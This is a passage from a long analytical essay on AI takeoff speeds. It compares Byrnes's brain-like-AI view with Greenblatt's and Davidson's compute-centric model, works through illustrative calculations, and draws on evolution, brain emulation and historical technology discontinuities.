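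He admits that there could be 10,000 small obstacles instead of one large one, but thinks a simple core makes this unlikely. If researchers do get stuck on details, he expects them to find the answers in neuroscience. Once they understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could draw on roughly 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". In a note from July 2026, he attributes the long series of efficiency improvements in language models to their reliance on data and compute, and he doesn't expect the same from a brain-like method.

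Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck would be that early versions are inefficient. This would answer the challenge if making them efficient took years. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that researchers will quickly assemble everything from the neuroscience literature, as Byrnes imagines, especially before AI can automate AI research.

Greenblatt has to defend an even larger obstacle than the one Byrnes asks for, because hundreds of person-years of work would not be enough to make the transition gradual. Once a method had done something clearly impressive, laboratories could put hundreds of people on it, and 300 researchers could do 300 person-years of work in a year if they divided it well. With 1,000 researchers, a three-year transition would require either about 3,000 person-years of work or an obstacle that extra staff can't remove quickly, such as a shortage of chips or experiments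 that must be run in sequence.

Byrnes asks people to name the bottleneck in a machine that nobody has designed, so their failure to name one is weak evidence that none exists. He also has to explain why the method would still be unimpressive after decades of work, then reach superintelligence after a few more person-years. He argues that impressive work already requires almost everything that superintelligence requires. A reader who rejects that claim can expect some obstacles to remain after the method becomes useful, even without knowing what they are.

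### Takeoff without self-improvement

Many accounts of a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. Byrnes expects an abrupt takeoff without it. If developers had an AI that learns as well as a capable person, they could run it faster, give it the equivalent of more neurons, make it more interested in ideas than in status or gossip, and run a million copies that share what they learn. Byrnes thinks these changes would already produce superintelligence, without the AI having to discover a better algorithm.

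Self-improvement could then make takeoff even faster, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten the last part of an already short period. Most of the gain in this scenario comes before AI contributes much to the research, so Christiano's series of shrinking doubling times doesn't describe it, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research only slowly would not count for much against Byrnes.

This is also where Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky, whose overall picture is otherwise close to his own. Byrnes cites Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) as an example of the older argument. In his summary, Yudkowsky considered human brains comically inefficient and human institutions even worse, and so expected AI to become far better than people at AI research and to improve itself rapidly. Byrnes thinks this emphasizes the wrong part of the process, because an AI that excels at AI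 research will do so by being good at working things out in general, and so will be good at everything else too. By then, he says, "the critical and controversial part" is over. If he is right, people who wait to worry until an AI starts redesigning itself will be waiting too long.

### Coding agents and jobs

By early 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write and test software with little supervision, had become much better. Liron, a career software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes in their interview that he hardly looked at his own code any more. Byrnes hadn't installed one himself, but he believed the reports and called the agents an important development. He also accepted that language models could write almost all the software people want from day to day. When Liron asked whether they had gone further than he expected, Byrnes said he had never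 had a strong opinion but supposed he would have been surprised.

Byrnes attributed part of this success to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on specialised data and training environments for programming. He said people shouldn't assume that language models will do as well at everything else. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and never put it online, he would be better at using it than a coding agent would.

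He had also stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because the word suggests that they will stop improving at everything. He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will never match a human brain in some abilities. This claim states his view more accurately but is harder to test, because he can accept almost any new benchmark record as progress in some other ability.

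Liron expected mass unemployment first and a sudden takeoff a couple of years later. Byrnes expected "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss". He would bet, without much confidence, against AI taking over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years. He thought language models couldn't replace everyone. He had no doubt that their successor could do every human job, but he expected it to change the world before employers had time to replace everyone with it.

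He would not commit to a particular unemployment figure. If unemployment did pass 10% or 20%, he said, this might be because many jobs need little concept-building, which people do better than language models. So a wave of unemployment caused by language models would count against the order of events he expects, but would be only weak evidence about how suddenly a brain-like method would arrive.

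### The premise he doesn't defend

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever further training or tools developers give them, but that he won't argue for this claim there. He repeated the claim in the 2026 discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, writing that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He again said that he was stating an opinion without defending it, and he found it hard to turn the opinion into concrete predictions.

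Byrnes gives some of his reasons elsewhere. In the interview, he asked Liron to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy. Byrnes doubts that the models would, because most of what they know is in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while new ideas would exist only in the limited text that a model can read at one time. He thinks that building new concepts on other new concepts for years requires a system that keeps changing its weights in a way that makes it wiser instead of degrading its thinking.

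AI researchers call this ability continual learning. Byrnes's March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argued that a model can't acquire it by imitating people. He added in the comments that developers might still build a working system around a language model, with the ability coming from ordinary code that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop. The post didn't address whether such a system could exist. So even if his argument about imitation is right, it doesn't establish that language models can never have continual learning.

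Some people who build language models expect to solve the problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both work for a company that sells language models. Neither statement shows that a solution would be good enough for the open-ended invention Byrnes has in mind.

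Byrnes also doubts that language models will be more than research tools in inventing their successor. If he is wrong and they invent it almost by themselves, he isn't sure he cares, because he wants to prepare for what the new method does once it exists.

Someone can accept Byrnes's opinion of language models without accepting the rest of his view. Greenblatt also thinks that scaling up language models probably won't be enough, but he still expects a gradual transition. Byrnes's conclusion that the automation stage belongs to language models also depends on his claims that the next method will do nothing impressive until it is nearly finished, and that finishing it will then take very little work.

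## The view that it depends on how much compute and research a route needs

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much improvement remains once a new method has become useful. A forecaster with no opinion about the brain can work out how long the automation stage would last for each possible amount. On this view, any method could have a long stage or almost none, depending on how much improvement remains and how fast developers can achieve it.

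### Distance divided by speed

The most detailed calculation of this kind assumes that AI progress is mainly a matter of effective compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, approximates the length of the stage as

$$\text{length of stage} \approx \frac{\text{effective-compute gap}}{\text{average speed of crossing it}}$$

The gap is between an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can readily do them all. Davidson's best guess is that it is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

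Davidson reached this figure by weighing conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more such improvements might cross the gap, which would take about five tenfold steps ($300^2 = 90{,}000$). Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. In the data he uses, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large would take about 24 such increases, adding 120 IQ points, which he thinks would be enough. That is one or two steps, depending on how training compute grows with size. He admits that this extrapolates far beyond the data.

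The comparison with brains also puts intelligence on a single scale. An AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others could do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest, so the gap may be wider than brain sizes suggest. It would be wider still, at over five steps, if AI could learn the easy fifth by practising on tasks that take seconds but needed tasks that take months to learn the rest. But firms often have to reorganise a job before AI can do part of it. If reorganising is difficult, partial automation may become worthwhile only shortly before full automation does, which would make the gap narrower.

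The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of how much developers spend on the run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficient the software is. Davidson first considers how fast it would grow if developers used their AIs only for demonstrations and never put them to work. After investors "wake up" to AI's potential, he expects the largest run's share of the world's AI chips to triple every year until it hits a limit. Effective compute would then grow by about 0.7 steps a year at first, and by about 0.4 once developers had no more chips to reassign. At those speeds, a four-step gap would take about eight years to cross. A two-step gap would take only two or three years, because reassigning chips would cover half of it.

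His full model adds further delays to human investment, which lengthen the stage to about 12 years. It then includes research done by AI, which shortens the stage to about five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median stage lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years, which is longer because the stage starts earlier. In some simulations, AI already does most AI research by the time it can do a fifth of all cognitive work.

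Davidson then lowered the median amount of computation needed for full automation by a factor of 100,000, and the median stage shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower requirement leaves less room for a gap, which can't be wider than the distance between the largest training run so far and the one that achieves full automation. It also leaves developers with more chips to reassign. In this model, then, the same method has a shorter stage when full automation needs less computation.

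### Why automated research spreads the change out

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, says the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades. The shift is unlikely to be instantaneous, partly because an AI's work on better AI takes time to have an effect. Training a leading model takes about three months, though smaller improvements to an existing model take less. A new chip design takes many months to reach the factories and produce a stock of chips, and building new factories takes years.

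AI also takes over the research itself gradually where tasks are varied, nobody has data on them yet, or each attempt takes a long time. These problems are smallest in software research, which people do entirely on computers and have documented extensively online. They are larger in chip design and largest in chip production. Forethought therefore expects AI to take over software research most suddenly, and reports very speculative estimates that progress would then be 2 to 20 times as fast as before. Specialists interviewed about AI design tools thought a narrow AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people might double or quadruple the pace of hardware progress over the next year.

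How far these delays apply to a new method depends on how much compute and data it needs. If a brain-like learner trained in two weeks on ten chips, as Byrnes guesses, its training lag would be two weeks and its developers wouldn't have to wait for factories. It also wouldn't need records of each new task if it learned on the job as people do. Such a method would avoid most of the delays Forethought describes, so Byrnes could accept everything Forethought says about them and still expect an abrupt takeoff.

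### Which of the inputs carry over

Davidson's model leaves out new kinds of algorithm, so some of its inputs describe only current methods. Others describe chips, factories or how research teams work.

| Input | Davidson's main evidence | Use for a different method |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-compute gap | Language-model training runs and benchmarks, brain sizes, difficulty of reorganising jobs | Little, except for the evidence about jobs |
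| Computation needed for full automation | Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy model that drew on comparisons with brains and evolution | Little, since a new method might need far less |
| Software progress | Past efficiency gains in machine learning | Little, since a new method would have its own rate |
| Computation per dollar | How chips improved as spending on chip research grew | Applies if the method runs on similar chips |
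| Growth in chip spending | Semiconductor revenue, factory construction, wartime munitions | Applies if the method needs more chips than developers already have |
| Slowdown from tasks AI can't do | Economic evidence on how well one input can replace another | Applies broadly, though the evidence is weak |

The inputs that carry over mostly concern how fast developers can add resources, while the others determine how much they have to add. In his review of the model for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly objects that a new kind of AI might get better results with less computation than today's systems use, and that a clever enough person might invent it at any time. He concludes that Davidson's model is about how the current kind of AI will develop, and that people who expect a new kind won't like it. Davidson's three-year median therefore can't be used to estimate how long a brain-like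 method would take, although the method of dividing distance by speed still applies.

### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Let the gap be $G$ tenfold steps of effective compute, and let $r$ be the number of steps a year that researchers would manage without help from AI. Suppose that the automated share of research, $f$, rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 across the gap. After $x$ steps,

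$$f = 0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{x}{G}$$

Suppose also that the unautomated tasks are strict bottlenecks. Extra AI work on the automated tasks then achieves nothing, but people can spend all their time on the tasks that remain. When AI does half the tasks, they can do the other half twice as fast. In general research runs $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, the same expression as in the chain-reaction model of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky. Effective compute grows by $r/(1-f)$ steps a year. Dividing each small piece of the gap by this speed and adding up the times gives the length of the stage, $T$, in years:

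$$T = \int_0^G \frac{1-f}{r}\,dx = \frac{0.8}{r}\int_0^G\left(1-\frac{x}{G}\right)dx = \frac{0.4\,G}{r}$$

Without help from AI, the stage would last $G/r$ years, so automation shortens it by a factor of 2.5. Davidson's simulations gave the same factor, and he derives it from a very similar toy model in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition of his report.

At $r = 1$, effective compute would grow tenfold a year without AI's help. This is about twice the average speed in Davidson's demonstration-only case and closer to recent measurements for language models. With a gap of $G = 4$, the stage lasts 1.6 years. With a gap of $G = 0.5$, which is about a threefold increase in effective compute, it lasts 0.2 years.

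Automated research may not be able to speed up everything. Suppose that half of the starting pace comes from hardware growth that research can't accelerate. The speed is then

$$\frac{r}{2} + \frac{r}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Writing $u = 1-f$, which falls from 0.8 to 0 over the stage, gives

$$T = \frac{G}{0.8}\int_0^{0.8}\frac{2u}{r(1+u)}\,du = \frac{2.5\,G}{r}\left(0.8-\ln 1.8\right) \approx \frac{0.53\,G}{r}$$

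The stage now lasts about 2.1 years for the wide gap and 3.2 months for the narrow one.

Assuming strict bottlenecks is also pessimistic about how much AI can help. Under Davidson's best guess for how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another, research could run up to $1/(1-f)^3$ times as fast with unlimited AIs. The same integration then gives $0.128\,G/r$. The table compares all these cases at $r = 1$.

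| Gap | No help from AI | Half the pace is fixed hardware growth | Strict bottlenecks | Weaker bottlenecks, unlimited AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G = 8$ | 8 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 1 year |
| $G = 4$ | 4 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| $G = 1$ | 1 year | 6.4 months | 4.8 months | 7 weeks |
| $G = 0.5$ | 6 months | 3.2 months | 2.4 months | 3 weeks |

The stage is slowest at the beginning. With strict bottlenecks, raising the automated share from 20% to 60% takes three quarters of the time. For the four-step gap, AI would take over the last tenth of research in about nine days, during which effective compute would triple. This is impossible with training runs that take three months, so for language models the training lag would add some months at the end. If the gap were only half a step, the lag might last longer than the entire calculated stage.

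#### The same calculation in labour

If a method needs 30 person-years of research after it becomes impressive, which is Byrnes's highest guess, 100 researchers who can divide the work perfectly would finish in under four months. Davidson's model includes a penalty for adding people. His sensitivity analysis ranks this penalty third among the inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, after both the computation needed for full automation and the gap. If 15 researchers would take two years, and each doubling of the staff makes progress only 60% faster, 100 researchers would need about six and a half months.

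Language models appear to need far more research. In a sample problem from Davidson's work, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 person-years. If better software had to supply two of the four tenfold steps, its efficiency would have to double nearly seven times, which would take over 260,000 person-years even if the doublings didn't get harder. This estimate is very rough, but it is almost 9,000 times Byrnes's highest guess. No plausible change in assumptions about how well researchers work together would close that gap.

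### What the two sides would have to disagree about

The dispute is mostly about the size of the gap, $G$. With $r = 1$ and strict bottlenecks, a six-month stage, the lower end of Greenblatt's expectation, requires a gap of 1.25 steps, or about 18 times as much effective compute. A two-week stage requires a gap of about a tenth of a step, or 25% more effective compute. Crossing this smaller gap would take only about five weeks even with no help from AI, so someone who accepts it can't expect a long stage, however pessimistic they are about automated research.

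For a method that needs little compute, $G$ has to exclude any gains developers can get immediately by using a bigger computer. If a method first shows promise on ten chips, a large laboratory could move it to 10,000 chips by taking over an existing cluster. Those three tenfold increases in computing power might take days. A thousandfold shortfall in efficiency would therefore produce a long stage only if developers had already been running the method on the biggest computers they could get. Greenblatt expects large computers to come first in this way, and his argument relies heavily on that claim.

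The speed of research could also differ between methods. Researchers may find large improvements to a new algorithm much faster than they now do for language models, and a high enough $r$ would make even a wide gap quick to cross. But $r$ would have to be very high for the disagreement to be about $r$ rather than $G$. Crossing a four-step gap in two weeks with strict bottlenecks requires an $r$ of about 42, meaning that people working without AI would improve effective compute tenfold every nine days.

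### Jumps, experiments and restraint

The illustration assumes that the automated share rises evenly, and Davidson likewise assumes that abilities improve continuously as developers add resources. He gives about a 6% chance to a single jump around the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress. When he adjusted his results for what the model leaves out, he added about ten percentage points to the probability of a stage shorter than a year, mostly because such jumps are possible.

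The timing of a jump makes a large difference. With a four-step gap, strict bottlenecks and $r = 1$, the stage would last 1.6 years without a jump. Greenblatt gives the example of an advance worth 400 times the effective compute, or 2.6 steps. If it came at the beginning of the stage, it would remove the slow early part and leave about 2.3 months. If it came at the end, people would already have had about 11 months of warning. People could also get little warning even if the stage were not shortened. If AI could do only a fifth of the research until the end of the gap and then suddenly became able to do all of it, the stage would last 3.2 years, but people would have seen only that first fifth automated before the jump.

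The need to run experiments limits how much extra thinking can help. Davidson's model treats computing power for experiments as something that additional AI researchers can't replace. Alexander describes the sceptics' version, in which the first few thousand AIs do all the work that doesn't require a long training run and the rest wait for the run to finish. If a shortage of experiments prevents research from ever going more than twice as fast as people alone would manage, the four-step automation stage lengthens only from 1.6 years to 2.2. The limit matters more between full automation and superintelligence.

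Better judgement about which experiments to run would loosen the limit, but a single figure for the automated share doesn't capture that judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates current growth in compute and algorithms, and its median date for AI to do over 99% of AI research is late 2032. It has the same limitation, because it doesn't treat research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, separately from software engineering. Superhuman taste might make AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, so METR presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of what happens next.

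Developers could also decide to go slowly. Davidson wrote in Planned Obsolescence that laboratories could choose not to use AI to speed up AI research, though they would be tempted to use it. He thought they would be more likely to hold back if they had already made specific, verifiable commitments. In the illustration, doing without AI's help for the whole stage adds 2.4 years when the gap is four steps but only 3.6 months when it is half a step. If one developer abandoned the policy partway through, it would get the postponed speed-up immediately, as Christiano warned. Competitors who had kept to the policy would then have to decide whether to abandon it too.

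## Whether incomplete versions of a method do useful work

An automation stage requires unfinished systems that are worth using. Davidson assumes such systems will exist, since his calculation starts from an AI that can already do a fifth of cognitive work. Byrnes doubts that his method will ever produce a useful unfinished system. Each side cites supporting precedents from evolution, neuroscience or the history of engineering.

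### Small steps in a training run and in a research field

One reason for treating language models as a special case is the way gradient descent searches. In an online debate over a pessimistic forecast for language models, a reader suggested that small improvements to these models might add up to general intelligence, much as small genetic changes added up to human intelligence. The forecast's author replied that qualitative change builds up like this only in a continuous search, such as evolution or gradient descent, which makes tiny adjustments to a design and keeps the ones that help. He thought human invention proceeds by jumps, since nobody arrived at the aeroplane by modifying carriages or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT.

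According to the full argument, a continuous search needs a common medium that can express any design, as a genome or the numbers in a neural network can. It also needs a path between any two designs on which every intermediate design works. Engineers have no such medium. His example from AI was the change from simple, fully connected networks to the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

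This overstates what evolution and gradient descent can do. A species can't evolve a better body through a long series of unfit intermediates, and gradient descent only follows paths along which the error falls. Both mostly take steps that improve fitness or reduce error, but those measures may have little to do with useful work. A network's error can fall for a long time before the network does anything worth paying for. Evolution had been improving animals for about 500 million years before any of them could do work such as bookkeeping.

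The argument also conflates three processes. Within a training run, gradient descent adjusts a single network for weeks or months, and the error on the training data determines each adjustment. A company with a series of products periodically trains a new network, usually a larger one with a few changes to the training recipe, and its customers decide whether the result is worth the money. Researchers in a field change the recipe itself over many years and abandon approaches that look hopeless. Language models took over work through a series of products, each the result of a completed training run. Gradient descent doesn't explain that series, so whether a method uses gradient descent doesn't determine whether it has an automation stage.

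Other participants in the debate objected that steady progress requires many small, separate improvements, not a continuous space of designs. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the training time to a fifteenth with 21 distinct innovations to almost every part of the system. On average, each made training about 14% faster ($15^{1/21} \approx 1.14$).

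They also doubted that the transformer was a single leap. Attention, its central mechanism, had been important in machine translation for three years before it, and older networks had already improved steadily with scale. A chart of how well the best systems predicted text shows no clear break when the transformer arrived, and the slope changed by less than a factor of two, if at all. One participant calculated that the slope would have to change by about a factor of eight for an innovation to lead to an AI takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress.

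The forecaster answered that the best technology for a job often doesn't descend from the previous best, since cars did not come from horse-breeding. His opponents accepted this, but noted that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. The forecaster guessed that this happens because a new approach starts out promising in theory but very bad in practice, and people tinker with it until it is marginally better than the old one, when it becomes commercially viable. Performance then looks continuous even though the design is completely different. He added that his argument had been about designs, not about how suddenly performance would rise.

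With that concession, the local-search argument no longer supports a sudden takeoff, but his guess about cars does describe the conditions for one. The new approach does much of its improving while it is still worse than the old one and few people use it. How much warning people get depends on how fast the new approach is improving when it overtakes the old one. Early cars were improving slowly. Machine translation improved faster, with neural networks starting to replace elaborate hand-designed systems in 2014 and soon surpassing them.

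### Twenty parts of a brain

In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a reader used evolution to argue for a gradual transition. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm, and it keeps only changes that help at the time. So the algorithm must consist of many innovations, each useful when it appeared. There were perhaps twenty, which the genome has plenty of room for. Researchers who had found some of these might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take a long time.

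Suppose each of the twenty parts doubles the system's efficiency. A version with ten of them would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much computation as the complete one, which is about the gap Greenblatt imagines for an early brain-like AI. A large laboratory could make up for that with more chips and have a useful system with only half the parts. If the system instead did nothing until all twenty parts were present, more chips would not make an incomplete version useful.

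The reader admitted that the parts needn't be equally valuable, and that one might provide most of the benefit even if every earlier step had helped a little. Byrnes instead replied that many parts of the brain are essential, and that a system without them would fail even the much lower test of doing something impressive that language models can't do.

Another participant pointed out that people who copy a finished machine may assemble it in a different order from the one in which it developed. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that all ran, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. He also thought that rats might already have all the fundamental insights. To get from rats to people, evolution had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, whereas a researcher could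 change one number and buy more chips.

Whether the steam-engine problem arises depends on how well the copiers understand the machine. Copiers who know that steam can push a piston can build a crude pump first and improve it, while those who know only the shapes of the parts have to wait until they have all of them. Byrnes expects researchers to understand the cortex's algorithm in outline before they fill in the details, which makes them more like the pump-builders. Early versions are therefore more likely to run, although they might still be useless.

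A shift in the meaning of "useful" also weakens the evolutionary argument. Each step in evolution was useful because it helped an animal survive and reproduce. An AI as clever as a rat might be valuable in a robot, but it would not do a noticeable share of human intellectual work. The same would be true of the early robotics products that Byrnes allows for.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that intelligence can have a threshold. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had no dramatic consequences, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Developers might likewise make their models a hundred times larger every few years and usually see an ordinary improvement, but once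 get a model that could conquer the world.

Alexander tried converting this into calendar time. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, and animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which is too short for a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

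Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano thinks AI developers look for usefulness from the start and would make such an easy improvement early, so an AI at the "chimpanzee" level would already have a good part of a human's economic value.

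*Continuing the takeoffs debate* named this the changing selection pressures argument and complained that few people had examined it. One reply to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* was that there obviously were, because such changes were how humans evolved. The respondent thought the real question was whether human designers would fail to find such changes for their AIs.

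Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected people for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear physics. He conceded that generality should develop somewhat differently when designers aim for it, but he saw no reason to expect that a slightly shallower and narrower AI would come first and already matter.

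Christiano's reply works well for language models, which companies constantly test on the tasks customers want done, but less well for Byrnes's method. Researchers can't select early versions for usefulness if none of those versions can beat a language model at any useful task. They would have to judge those versions by other signs, such as scores on toy problems or resemblance to what neuroscientists see in the cortex. Christiano himself says that technologies often change rapidly in features that nobody is optimising. If usefulness is one of those features while the method is in development, then by his own principle it could increase suddenly.

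There is also some doubt about what made humans so different. One popular explanation is culture. Once people could pass on more than each generation lost, knowledge accumulated, and a small difference in brains had enormous effects. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, so culture let humans pass on far more than before. AI developers can already copy everything a network has learned, so AI can't get the same jump by gaining that ability later. However, an AI that crossed some threshold in its ability to learn could use the knowledge humans have already written down, and wouldn't need thousands of generations to accumulate it.

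We can't tell from the evidence which trait mattered. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes have kept evolving for around ten thousand generations in environments shaped by culture, so children's unusual capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of the transition instead of its cause. Chimpanzees and macaques also have some culture, so the threshold may have been less sharp than it looks. The human case shows that a modest change in a brain can have huge effects when nothing has been selecting for those effects, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology whose designers want them.

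### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation, which would copy the brain without understanding it, is the hardest case for the claim that every method has an automation stage. It would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model on a computer, so that it behaved as the original person would. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They assume that engineers need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which they interact, but not an explanation of how the whole produces intelligence.

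The milestones in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* begin with pieces of nervous system such as a retina. Next come the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, then an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The roadmap predicts some income along the way, from virtual animals for testing drugs and from pattern-recognition devices based on partial results. None of these earlier stages could replace an accountant, but the first good emulation of an accountant could, and a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

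An emulation might also be incomplete because it copies a whole human brain inaccurately. People can lose some neurons and keep working, so a slightly faulty copy might be employable. Nobody knows how much error an emulation could contain before it behaved like someone with a severe brain injury. If even small errors had that effect, there would be few useful versions between a research project and a worker who can do almost anything the original person could.

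#### Which requirement comes last

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the pace would depend on which of three capabilities (scanning, interpreting the scans and simulating the result) developers acquired last.

If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, researchers will already be able to scan and model any brain, but will only be able to run small ones. They will emulate larger animals as computers improve, which gives society time to adapt to the prospect of human emulations. If the last requirement is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neural models, computers will already be powerful enough, and a fairly small project could move rapidly from simple animals to people once that problem is solved. If scanners are good enough but too slow, the pace would fall between these two cases and depend on how much investors spent on more scanners.

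Even if brain emulation develops gradually, people would see signs of what may be coming before they had an emulation that could do useful work. A mouse emulation, for example, would not automate office work. An automation stage could still follow the first human emulation if that emulation were too expensive to replace most employees.

To illustrate how long such a stage might last, suppose the first human emulation costs \$100 million a year to run and the price of computing halves every two years. The cost would take about 20 years to fall a thousandfold, to \$100,000. Emulations would replace the best-paid people first. If their price had to fall tenfold between competing with the best-paid workers, who together earn a fifth of all wages, and undercutting nearly everyone, the automation stage would last between six and seven years. Now suppose the neuroscience is ready only 20 years after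 the computers are. The first emulation would then cost \$100,000 a year, and the original \$100 million budget would pay for a thousand of them.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) applied the same reasoning to AI in general in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They examined the argument that cheap computers as powerful as the brain will lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. Critics usually object that having the hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. Sandberg (2010) explained in a summary on his blog, *Why early singularities are softer*, that the speed of the transition depends on whether the critics are right. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and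 the developers can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

The two men saw some evidence for a software limit. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. They thought insights and experiments may have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

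Language models have mostly behaved like the hardware-limited case, since the strongest use about as much computing as their developers can buy. Byrnes's method, which needs a single gaming chip in a world full of data centres, is an extreme version of the software-limited case. If half-finished software can work by using a thousand times as much hardware, developers will use the spare hardware to run it, leaving little when the software is complete. If early versions are useless, as Byrnes claims, all of the spare hardware will still be available at that point.

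In brain emulation, extra computing can make up for not knowing which details matter, but it can't supply connections that the scanner missed. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to simulate the brain in more detail than later ones, because researchers wouldn't yet know what they could leave out.

Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the Oxford workshop, expected emulations to be the first human-level AIs, but he argued in 2008 that the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A gradual revolution could still be very quick. In a passage that Econlib reproduced, he considers a transition that speeds up growth by as large a factor as the last two did and is proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Within three years of the first noticeable change, world output would begin doubling every year, and it might grow a millionfold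 in the two years after that. He reached these figures by extending the pattern of past growth, so they can't be used to predict which part of emulation will come last.

Emulation is a good counterexample to the claim that every conceivable route has an automation stage. It is weak evidence against the narrower claim about routes developers would really take, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom also noted that partial success might help ordinary AI, if researchers could run the cortex's circuits and learning rules as a general learning system. Such a system would be close to what Byrnes expects, and would probably come before anyone emulated a whole person.

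### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides appeal to past inventions. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano cites ships, computers and chess programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) went beyond hand-picked examples and collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

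The researchers measured every new data point in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was over 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

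*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and that 12 of the 38 trends studied contained one. It also describes the background to each event. For the present question, the size of the jump matters less than what the technology was doing before it.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Earlier versions |
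|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 | Telegraphs already in use on land |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Smaller steamships in regular service |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 350 | Aeroplanes with too short a range |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | No weaker nuclear bombs |
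| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets with shorter ranges |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A related material the year before |

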